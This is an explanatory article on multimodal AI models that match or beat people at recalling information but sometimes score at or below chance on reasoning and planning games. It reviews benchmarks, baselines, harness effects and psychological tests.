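# Super-human memory and below-chance reasoning in multimodal AI models, and what uneven abilities mean for measuring general intelligence

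## Memory, reasoning, chance and human level: the terms of the comparison

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, such as text, images, audio or video. Researchers call a model omni-modal if it handles all four. They compare multimodal models with each other and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On some benchmarks since 2025, some models have beaten people at holding and repeating information, while some models, not always the same ones, have done no better than random guessing on tasks that require reasoning or planning.

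*OmniPlay* (Bie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models and people on two games that show the contrast. At the hardest level of Myriad Echoes, 15 icons in a grid light up one after another, each with a sound, and the player must report the order and then click the icons in that order. The best model far outscored people at this game. In Phantom Soldiers in the Fog, the player commands a squad from a top-down map, one command per turn. Some objectives stay hidden until a soldier discovers them, and soldiers drift from the coordinates the player gives them. On the hardest map, two of the six models did worse than a program issuing random commands.

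### Four things called memory

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights store facts from the training data as statistical patterns. They contain no log of past conversations, as *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A quiz question tests the model's memory for these facts, and a model that fails typically invents an answer and states it confidently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, suggest testing for this by asking about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored zero on avoiding such inventions.

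In-context memory is the use of information still present in the model's current input, or context, which includes the conversation so far and any documents, images or sounds in it. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Children's Intelligence Tests Pose Challenges for MLLMs?*, note that a multimodal model can reread the whole history at every step, whereas a person has to reconstruct it. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) puts the context of leading models at millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), though a model's use of a passage also depends on where the passage appears in the context. In-context memory is also temporary, since the system typically discards its internal state once a run ends, according to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026). The icon game mostly tests this kind of memory. In its clicking phase, the prompt supplies the sequence as written coordinates, so the model only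 has to keep its place in the list.

In psychology, human working memory means holding and manipulating a small amount of information for a short time after it is no longer present. In a digit-span test, a person hears a string of digits and repeats it. In an N-back test, the person watches a stream of items and says whether the current one matches the one N steps earlier. Either test changes when a model takes it as text, because the earlier items remain in the context and the model can look back at them. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* and built tests in which the crucial information never appears in the input.

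In the simplest of these tests, the researchers told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. In separate trials, 200 for each number, they then asked whether the number was 1, 2, and so on. A player who settles on one number each time would truthfully say yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the rates of "yes" across all ten should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05 because the models said no to nearly everything. Even a sum near 1 is weak evidence that a model has settled on a number. One version of GPT-4o reached 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0 with thirty.

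Huang and colleagues also tested models with a number trick. The model imagines four numbers, then duplicates, shuffles and discards them as instructed. The number left at the end should match the one it set aside along the way. Models that answered directly succeeded in at most 26 percent of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, succeeded in all 150 trials, but OpenAI's o4-mini, also a reasoning model, succeeded in only 36 percent.

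Researchers disagree about whether the written version counts. Huang and colleagues call it a bypass and compare it to a calculator, since schools still test arithmetic even though calculators exist. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, instead want tests to measure how well a system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, because the human division into short-term and long-term memory may not apply to machines. Their rule seems better for judging whether a system can do a job. A claim of super-human working memory needs Huang and colleagues' stricter rule, because people set digit-span records without writing the digits down.

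Long-term memory means keeping what was learned in one session for use in later ones, without anyone supplying it again. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with questions about yesterday's conversation or the film from last weekend, and they gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero on every part. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, observes that many models rely instead on very large contexts or on retrieval from an outside store. Companies have also added memory features to their products, beginning with ChatGPT in February 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept retrieval from a database as a substitute for learning, whereas Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in modules. The zeros therefore describe 2025 models under Hendrycks and colleagues' strict rule, and a later product may well recall last week's conversation.

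Success at one of these four implies nothing about the others, because they depend on different parts of the system. Training fixes the weights before a conversation begins, and the context lasts only as long as the run, so neither keeps new information after the run ends. For example, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which puts the scores of Hendrycks and colleagues on a scale of 0 to 100, gives GPT-5 a score of 100 for working memory in text, 0 for working memory in sound, and 0 for every kind of long-term storage. Both that paper and *AI Meets Brain* use "working memory" for what a model does with its context, which is called in-context memory above.

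### Reasoning and planning

Burnell and colleagues define reasoning as the ability to draw valid conclusions and make inferences by applying logical principles. They would not normally count automatic pattern matching. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize novelty, and their "on-the-spot" reasoning covers problems that a person cannot solve from learned habits alone. Ye and colleagues add perception reasoning, in which the model must draw inferences directly from visual input, such as working out which piece is missing from a picture.

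Planning means devising a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Researchers define it in nearly the same way but classify it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues place it under reasoning, and Burnell and colleagues under executive functions, the abilities that regulate goal-directed behaviour. A typical written test is to plan a 14-day trip through three cities when only some pairs of cities have direct flights and the traveller must meet a friend on certain days. A typical game test is a maze with locked doors, where the player has to collect the right keys and reach a diamond in as few steps as possible.

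A game score measures more than the ability it is named after. The squad commander must read the map, follow spoken guidance and write the command in the required format before any plan can take effect, so a failure at any of these lowers the "planning" score.

### The random baseline

The random baseline is the score from choosing uniformly at random among the allowed answers or actions. It is 25 percent for a multiple-choice question with four options, and lower for tasks that need several correct choices in a row. Ye and colleagues list baselines of 25, 8 and 4 percent for the three levels of a jigsaw task, which match the chances of randomly picking one, two or three pieces out of four in the right order (1/4, 1/12 and 1/24).

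Guessers' scores also vary by chance, so a score near the baseline is weak evidence that a model is better or worse than a guesser. GPT-5, the best model on the easiest jigsaw level, solved 30 of 100 rounds. A guesser would average 25, with a standard deviation of about 4, and would reach 30 fairly often. At the hardest level, GPT-5 solved 1 round, while a guesser would average about 4 and do as badly as GPT-5 roughly one time in eleven.

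A score clearly below chance needs an explanation other than guessing. In one counting task, the player must collect an exact number of items, and random play succeeds in about 15 percent of rounds at the easiest level. GPT-4o succeeded in none of 100. Random play would fail all 100 rounds with a probability of less than one in ten million, so something pushed the model towards wrong answers. Ye and colleagues designed the task to test perception reasoning together with planning, and they trace most failures to a perceptual error, in which models mistake a cluster of two or three items for a single object.

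In a game, the chance baseline usually has to be measured by playing. Bie and colleagues ran a random agent, a program that picks uniformly from all available actions at each turn, through the same scenarios as the models and the people. It did surprisingly well on the hardest squad map, completing 46 percent of the objectives, presumably because soldiers sent all over a map reach some of them by accident. A model that keeps repeating one useless command will score below that, so a below-chance score can mean less in a game than in a multiple-choice test. It may show only that the model was passive or stuck.

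### The human baseline and the normalized score

"Super-human" means better than a particular group of people on the same task. Bie and colleagues used 12 experienced players, six women and six men, each with more than 500 hours of gaming experience and at least ten practice rounds per game. Burnell and colleagues recommend a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. Experienced gamers are a demanding comparison group for commanding a squad, but gaming experience probably helps much less with memorising 15 arbitrary icons.

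To put different games on one scale, Bie and colleagues combine the two baselines in a normalized performance score (NPS):

NPS = 100 × (model − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and the human average scores 100. The scale has no upper or lower limit.

In an invented memory game, random play earns 2 points, people average 10 and a model earns 14. The model's NPS is 100 × (14 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 150. In an invented planning game, random play earns 20 points, people average 80 and the same model earns 11. Its NPS there is 100 × (11 − 20) / (80 − 20) = −15.

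The unit of this scale is the gap between people's average score and the score from random play, which differs from game to game. If people had found the memory game harder and averaged 4 points instead of 10, the model's same 14 points would give an NPS of 100 × 12 / 2 = 600, four times the earlier figure. A very high NPS can therefore come from a strong model or from a task on which people barely beat chance, and the raw scores are needed to distinguish the two. Burnell and colleagues propose a measure without this problem, the percentage of people in the sample whom the system outperforms. This percentage cannot exceed 100, so it cannot show how far ahead of everyone a system is.

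### From a few tasks to general ability

A capability profile lists a system's scores on several abilities separately and compares each with human performance. Writers on AI often call an uneven profile "jagged". In their profile of GPT-5, Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage.

People's profiles are uneven too, but within limits. Someone who excels at one mental test tends to do well at others. This tendency has plenty of exceptions, but it is strong enough for a psychologist to estimate general ability from an hour or so of varied tasks. The standard classification of mental abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for the few dimensions behind the correlations among many test scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive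 coevolution* (2026) describes the theory's three levels: a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and short-term memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

People tend to make the same inference about machines. Most observers would think a person who could repeat 15 icons and sounds without a mistake was very bright, and would expect that person to manage the squad too. That expectation rests on a correlation found in people. A model has the sequence in front of it throughout, as no person taking the test does, so its icon score may not help predict how well it will plan. A few tasks can therefore stand in for general ability in machines only if machines' scores on them also rise and fall together, and for reasons that would extend to tasks nobody has tried.

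## Interactive tests, from 2025 to late 2026

In an interactive test, each action changes the situation the player faces next, so an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. OmniPlay is one of several benchmarks that test AI models on games like this. The others help show whether the contrast it found between memory and planning appears in different games, and whether it has lasted.

Models had scored below random play before OmniPlay. *GameBench* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 on strategy games that rarely feature in training data. GPT-3 did about as well as a random player, and GPT-4 did worse. Prompting the models to reason step by step helped, but people still beat every version.

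### Recall and planning in children's tasks

KidGym, Ye and colleagues' benchmark, has 12 tasks modelled on the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of intelligence tests. The player acts in a small grid world by choosing from a list of actions, such as picking up an apple or unlocking a door. Six tasks target one ability each, and six combine two. Ye and colleagues ran each model through 100 rounds of every task at each of three levels. The strongest models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The human players were university students aged 20 to 25, at least 30 for each task and level.

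| | Memory | Planning | Perception reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67 | 30 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 30 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 31 | 48 |
| Students | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The scores are success rates out of 100, and the hardest level counts for half. The models score much higher on memory than on planning, but their memory scores are far below the students'. This is partly because the memory score averages four tasks, and three of them also require something else, such as finding a route through a maze. The fourth tests only memory. The player sees some items, which are then hidden, and has to pick them out again. o3 succeeded in all 300 rounds and GPT-5 in 299. The students made no mistakes, so no model could show super-human memory on this task.

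The memory tasks were also easier for the models than for the students, because each prompt included every earlier picture from the round. The models could look back at what the students had to remember, so their perfect scores show only that they could find the right items in an earlier picture.

The maze with locked doors is the only KidGym task that tests planning alone, and a round counts as a success only if the player takes the best route. At the hardest level, random play succeeds in about 12 percent of rounds. GPT-5 succeeded in 11 of 100 rounds, o3 in 27 and GPT-4o in none, while the students succeeded in 97 percent. In a variant where a key of one colour opens a door of another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 1 of 100 rounds at the hardest level, compared with an expected 13 for random play. So KidGym contains below-chance planning scores, but the clearest ones belong to models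 that were not among the best even in 2025.

The planning scores also depended heavily on the instructions. In the main test, the prompt told the models to reply with a single letter. When Ye and colleagues asked for written reasoning before the letter, o3 succeeded in 73 rounds of the hardest maze, up from 27, and in 71 rounds of the hardest maze with a hidden diamond, up from 5. GPT-4o improved from 0 to 23 in the first maze and from 0 to 34 in the second. o3's two gains are clear exceptions to Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the new prompt made no substantial difference to o3, which reasons before answering anyway. The conclusion holds for most tasks. The reason for the gains is uncertain, but they show that o3's planning score of 30 understates what it could do in a maze.

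### When the player must decide what to remember

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam. An AI model wrote a simplified version of each game, and the researchers played it and asked for corrections until it worked. They then recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. Seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got the same two minutes of game time. The game paused every second while the model chose its next moves, so the models took at least 12 times as long as people.

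The human median in each game counts as 100. Ying and colleagues combine the game scores with a geometric mean, which low scores pull down much more than they would an ordinary average. For example, a model that scores 100 in one game and 1 (the lowest score allowed) in another gets 10, not 50.5. GPT-5.2 came first with 8.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 7.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 7.5. The models made almost no progress in 30 to 40 percent of the games. In most of the others they reached 10 to 30 percent of the human median, and they beat it in a few easy ones. Zero on this scale means no points, so a low score does not mean a model did worse than chance.

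Three of the researchers rated how much each game requires each of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The models did worst on games that require memory, planning, or learning how an unfamiliar game works. This contradicts the simple view that models have strong memory and weak reasoning.

The test setup explains at least part of the contradiction. At each pause, the model received recent screenshots, its recent actions and a scratchpad, a note that it rewrote each time and got back at the next pause. Anything no longer in the recent screenshots was lost unless the model had written it down. A player exploring a maze through a small window, for instance, has to judge which turnings will matter later. OmniPlay's icon game and KidGym's memory tasks don't require this judgment, because the prompt supplies what the player needs.

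The evidence for this weakness is thin, though. The average memory demand was only 0.20 out of 5, so about 80 or more of the 100 games required no memory, and memory was not the main demand in any of them. Games that require memory usually require other abilities too, and the models' scores fell steeply as games required more abilities. Low scores on these games may therefore reflect the difficulty of combining abilities. The evidence on planning is also thin, because planning was the main demand in only four games. The models averaged 3.6 on those four, compared with 15.5 on the 17 games that mainly test visual processing.

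Individual failures are also hard to interpret. In a puzzle about sorting coloured liquids into tubes, GPT-5.2 kept trying to pour one colour onto another, which the rules forbid. It may have lost track of its failed attempts, or seen them but not learned from them. It may also have misread the picture, since models sometimes mistook a half-full tube for an empty one. Slow reactions are a less likely cause of the low scores overall, because the best models did no better when Ying and colleagues looked only at games that require little timing.

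Better software around the model seems to help. On the ten public games, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 12.5, while Opus 4.5 in the ordinary setup scored 5.9. Because both the model and the software differed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### What memory and perception aids change

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests such software more directly by switching parts of it on and off. It compared 13 models with random play on six well-known video games. A perception aid replaces or supplements the screenshot with text, such as a list of where each box and wall is. A memory aid supplies recent states and moves, and written lessons from earlier mistakes. Without aids, 40 percent of the runs by models that accept images failed to beat random play, while 86.7 percent of runs with both aids beat it.

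In the sliding-tile game 2048, where the player merges equal numbers on a small board, random play scores 100.4. Three models scored far below that without help, and the memory aid brought all three up to about the random level:

| Model | No aid | Memory aid | Perception aid | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
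| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| o4-mini | 97.6 | 115.1 | 117.0 | 120.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |

A memory aid removed most of the deficit in these below-chance scores, even though they look like failures of planning. One plausible explanation is that a model with no record of its last move gets stuck, repeatedly choosing a direction in which no tile can slide. However, the aid also gave the weaker models some of o3's reasoning, because OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models in the test, wrote the lessons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already beat random play, gained nothing from the aid.

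Results differed in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The memory aid alone barely changed the scores, but the perception aid raised o4-mini's from 1.3 to 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.0 to 6.0. Those two models could evidently plan better than their scores from screenshots suggested. Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 0 with or without the aids.

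Those three models do not reason at length before they answer, and that seems to have mattered most in Sokoban. Even with both aids on, which gave the models the board as text and a record of their moves, the four models without such reasoning all scored 0, while all nine reasoning models in the test scored above 0. This suggests that planning was an obstacle for the four models. The comparison is weaker evidence than switching an aid on and off for the same model, because the reasoning models also differ from the others in other ways.

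Planning in games also improves with training. lmgame-Bench reports that training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on an easy version of Sokoban raised its success on that version from 11.3 to 24.2 percent. Its score also rose from 9.0 to 29.5 on a two-dimensional version of Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem it had not practised. Its score on school mathematics problems did not improve, so the training helped with similar planning tasks but not with reasoning in general.

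### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a benchmark of games that no player has seen before. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and comes with no instructions. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The player must try these out to discover how the game works and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) described the benchmark before its release and listed memory, exploration and planning among the abilities it would require.

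A model earns points for finishing levels in few actions. For each level it completes,

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

where the human figure is roughly the median among people who completed that level. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 earns 1 percent for the level, and one that takes twice as many actions as people earns 25 percent. The foundation caps the reward for beating people and gives later levels more weight. At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.1.

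These scores were tiny but not below chance. Apart from some easy opening levels, the designers aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries, so the random baseline is practically zero. The foundation states that people can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100 percent figure does not mean that a typical person can solve all the games.

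To play any of these games, a model needs a harness, which is software that turns the state of the game into a prompt and passes the model's reply back as an action. The harness also determines what the model receives from earlier turns and whether it has tools such as a calculator or a programming language. A harness can contain a lot of human ingenuity. One from Duke University let the model run code to search its own history of moves, and raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game. On another game, the same model scored 0 both with and without the Duke harness. The foundation therefore excludes harnesses written for these games from its official ranking and gives all models the same plain one.

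OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports that this standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model at the time, could see the past moves still in the record and the brief notes beside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

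OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but the foundation's tests of the next model also found a higher score with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results on private games from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. This second harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, much as OpenAI had done in July.

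Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the foundation's November results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
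| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The choice of harness changes which model looks best. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100 percent, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the harness that both models used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the September model, advertised a score of 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scores 62.7 percent on the benchmark's own software.

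The headline is an overstatement. OpenAI's July setup also kept the model's reasoning, but with that setup GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent on the easier games. On the standard harness, official scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent between the two models. The model therefore made a very large difference, and the adapted harness supplied no strategy for the games. The adapted harness is also closer to how people play in one respect, since people do not forget their plan after each move. The standard harness instead measures how well a model manages when it has to choose its own notes.

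With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the setting for no reasoning effort, while on the standard harness it never exceeded 62.7 percent at any effort setting. The information the model kept between turns mattered more than how long it thought at each turn. Its notes on the standard harness were good, with a compact shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans, but they evidently lost something that the adapted harness preserved. This is a limit on memory in a model that can clearly plan, but the preserved reasoning contains conclusions as well as observations, so memory alone cannot explain the gap.

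On these games, at least, the models' weakness in reasoning has not lasted. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapted harness at its highest effort setting, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they could solve the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong about the best models. It does not call the result proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

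ARC-AGI-3 is also a limited test of multimodal models because its harness supplies each grid as text, with no photographs, sound or video. A model could score 100 percent on it and still misread the map in OmniPlay's squad game. Other evidence from 2026 does include vision. OpenAI reports that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the adventure game Pokémon FireRed from screen images alone and won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. OpenAI chose to highlight these single successes and gave no human baseline or success rate, but they would be hard to achieve without planning over many steps.

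Progress has also been less even than one would expect from the ARC-AGI-3 scores. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (August 2026) found that leading language models were still unreliable in simple two-player games with no hidden information or randomness, where a program can compute the best move exactly.

### Games and paid work

A model can now do very well in unfamiliar games and still fail at most freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, the model that scored 79 percent on ARC-AGI-3. It reports about 21 percent for GPT-6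 Astra.

The two scales have different units, so the difference between 79 and 41.3 doesn't measure how uneven Fable 5.2 is. ARC-AGI-3 gives higher scores for finishing levels in fewer actions, while the index counts acceptable projects. ARC-AGI-3 also compares models with members of the public who were new to the games, and the index compares them with professionals doing their own job. Even so, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every game level but matched the professional on only about one project in five. We would expect few people who learned new games that quickly to do paid work that badly in fields they had studied.

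This present-day unevenness does not match the division between memory and reasoning. A freelance project may require an agent to interpret a client's wishes, work with unfamiliar files, remember earlier decisions and notice its own mistakes. The index records only whether the finished work was good enough, so a failed project, like the forbidden pours in the liquid puzzle, does not show which ability failed. Finding that out requires experiments that change one part of a task and hold the rest fixed.

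## Human psychological tests given to models

Unlike games and freelance projects, the tests psychologists have built over more than a century try to isolate one mental ability at a time. The best of these tests have norms, which are the scores of a large, representative sample of people, so a researcher can see where any new score falls within a population. KidGym only borrowed ideas from such tests, but other researchers have given models the tests themselves or close adaptations.

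### The Wechsler adult scale in 2024

Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and compared the models' scores with the norms for people aged 25 to 29 (*The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, 2024).

The working memory score combines three subtests. In Digit Span, the person repeats digits forwards, backwards or in ascending order. In Letter-Number Sequencing, the person is given a mixed string of letters and numbers and repeats the numbers in order, then the letters in alphabetical order. In Arithmetic, the person solves word problems without pen and paper.

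The perceptual reasoning score came from four subtests with pictures. In Matrix Reasoning, the person chooses the image that fills the gap in a pattern. In Visual Puzzles, the person chooses the pieces that make up a given shape. In Figure Weights, the person uses balanced scales to work out what would balance another scale. In Picture Completion, the person says what is missing from a picture, such as a woman's shadow.

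The table gives percentiles for the six models that accept images. A percentile is the share of people who score lower.

| | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | >99.9 | <0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | >99.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82 | 99.5 | <0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.7 | 99.9 | <0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99 | >99.9 | <0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10 |

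Three of the four text-only models also reached at least the 99.5th percentile on working memory. The fourth, a small model called Gemini Nano, scored at the 37th.

The working memory scores make the models seem more like a person with an exceptional memory than they are. The researchers typed the digits into the prompt instead of reading them aloud, so the digits stayed in the models' context. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of conversion gave the models an advantage in some cases. It occasionally put them at a disadvantage, because the prompts kept phrases such as "Listen" and some models replied that they could not hear.

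The test also has a low ceiling. Its longest forward string has nine digits, which 17.5 percent of people aged 25 to 29 can repeat. The models earned their very high percentiles by making almost no mistakes on any subtest. They therefore did better than nearly everyone in the norm sample, but on tasks that some people can also do perfectly.

Percentiles compare a model with people, not with random guessing, so the perceptual reasoning scores do not show that the models did worse than chance. For example, on a hypothetical test of 20 questions with five options each, random guessing would average 4 correct answers. If 99 percent of people answered at least 10 correctly, a model with 8 correct answers would fall below the 1st percentile despite scoring twice the chance average. In Picture Completion, the person names the missing part without being given options, so random guessing would score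 close to zero and no model could do much worse.

Averaging the subtests also hid some progress in reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 25th percentile on Matrix Reasoning and the 50th, the human average, on Figure Weights. It stayed below the 1st percentile on Visual Puzzles and Picture Completion, which depend more on seeing how parts fit together or noticing a detail. The same six models scored between the 84th and 95th percentiles on Similarities, a verbal subtest that involves explaining how two things are alike. Knowing what words mean helps on this subtest, but it also takes abstract reasoning. So even in 2024, the models were weak at reasoning about pictures but well above average at reasoning about words.

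### Visual reasoning in newer models

Some of the same researchers later tested newer models with new questions. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) modelled the questions on the Wechsler subtests but gave them a wider range of difficulty. They wrote one set of balance puzzles in two versions, one with pictures of scales and one with sentences describing the scales, and used the same kind of equations in both.

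| Percent correct | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance puzzles in words | 46 | 62 | 90 | 95 | 97 |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 31 | 28 | 69 | 92 | 97 |
| Completing a pattern | 29 | 36 | 62 | 84 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing | 53 | 55 | 63 | 69 | 80 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 39 | 56 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

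Random guessing would solve an average of 20 percent of the balance and pattern puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 13 of the 45 pattern puzzles, whereas guessing would average 9 and reach at least 13 about one time in ten. The model's 0.1st percentile score on the Wechsler version therefore probably reflected performance near chance rather than below it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 percentage points higher on the text version of the balance puzzles than on the picture version. The gap was about 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. Each version had only 39 puzzles, so a difference of a few points means little, but the disappearance of a 33-point gap is hard to attribute to luck.

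Galatzer-Levy and colleagues nevertheless conclude that visual reasoning develops more slowly because of a basic limitation in how the models are built, which more data and computing power may not overcome. Their table only weakly supports this. The models did improve later on pictures than on words, and they improved least at finding a missing detail. But even that score rose from 53 to 80 percent across successive versions, so the limitation may not be basic. The researchers also mention a simpler possible explanation, that the models had too little visual training data.

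The new digit strings, which are up to 1,600 digits long, show how much the Wechsler ceiling had hidden. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had scored above the 99.9th percentile on Digit Span, chose the correct reversed string in only 39 percent of the new questions, where guessing would give 25 percent. Later models made no mistakes. Each question contains both the original string and the four options, so a person could find the answer by checking the digits one by one, even though no one could hold 1,600 digits in mind. The test therefore measures accurate reading and comparison more than working memory.

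The new test has no human norms, so a score of 80 percent on the pattern puzzles cannot be converted to a percentile. Results also vary between kinds of visual puzzle. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a November study of visual reasoning in Turkish, found that models did much better on visual puzzles than on abstract questions like those in IQ tests. It infers that recognising visual patterns and discovering abstract rules are independent abilities. A difference in average scores cannot show that, because the abstract questions may be harder.

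### Speech and other sounds

The Wechsler study tested memory for spoken material without using any audio. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIL*, tested models that can process audio. They used CHC theory to choose 32 narrow abilities under five headings: auditory processing, reasoning, memory, knowledge and efficiency. They collected or made 5,306 questions about audio clips and gave them to 26 models.

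Each memory task uses sound differently. In the memory span task, the model receives an audio sequence of words and numbers and picks the option that lists them in the same order. In the working memory task, speakers keep changing a shopping list during a conversation, and the model must identify the final list. In free recall, someone inserts a burst of unrelated words into a dialogue, and the model must report them afterwards. Another task tests memory for sound patterns such as tones and voices.

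On the full set of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent on memory span and 93 percent on the changing lists. It scored only 59 percent on sound patterns, and no other model did better. The average over all 26 models was 61 percent for memory span and 37 percent for sound patterns.

Jin and colleagues describe this as a gap between memory for speech and memory for other sounds, but perception may account for some of it. In one of their example questions, the model must say how many speakers it heard, and a model that cannot tell the voices apart will fail however well it remembers the clip. Auditory processing, which includes judging pitch, rhythm and direction, was also the models' weakest area on average. A model can store a spoken list as words, but it has no similarly ready way to encode how a voice sounds.

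People answered only a 640-question subset, with 20 questions for each narrow ability. The 24 participants were adults with normal hearing. Each answered 100 questions and could play each clip only once. The next table covers this subset, so its figures differ from those above.

| Percent correct, 640-question subset | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Memory span | 98 | 100 |
| Changing lists | 57 | 100 |
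| Free recall | 27 | 99 |
| Sound patterns | 53 | 45 |
| Finding a common property or rule | 77 | 100 |
| Reasoning with quantities | 50 | 79 |
| Applying rules in sequence | 40 | 88 |
| Auditory processing, average | 64 | 61 |

On sound patterns, the model trailed people by fewer than two questions out of 20, a gap that would mean little on its own. But none of the 26 models reached the human average on this task or on auditory processing as a whole. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59 percent on the full set and people scored 53 percent on the subset, but these scores can't be meaningfully compared because the model and the people answered different questions.

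The reasoning results are the opposite of what OmniPlay would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 89 percent over the three reasoning tasks, compared with 56 percent for people, and 17 of the 26 models beat the human average. The test format favoured the models, though. In one task, a sniff means "reverse the list", a cough means "duplicate its items", and the listener applies several such rules in turn. A person who has heard the clip once must remember the sounds and every intermediate list, while a model can write out each step. Jin and colleagues accept that their human scores are not the upper limit of human reasoning. With pen and paper, people would probably close much of the gap.

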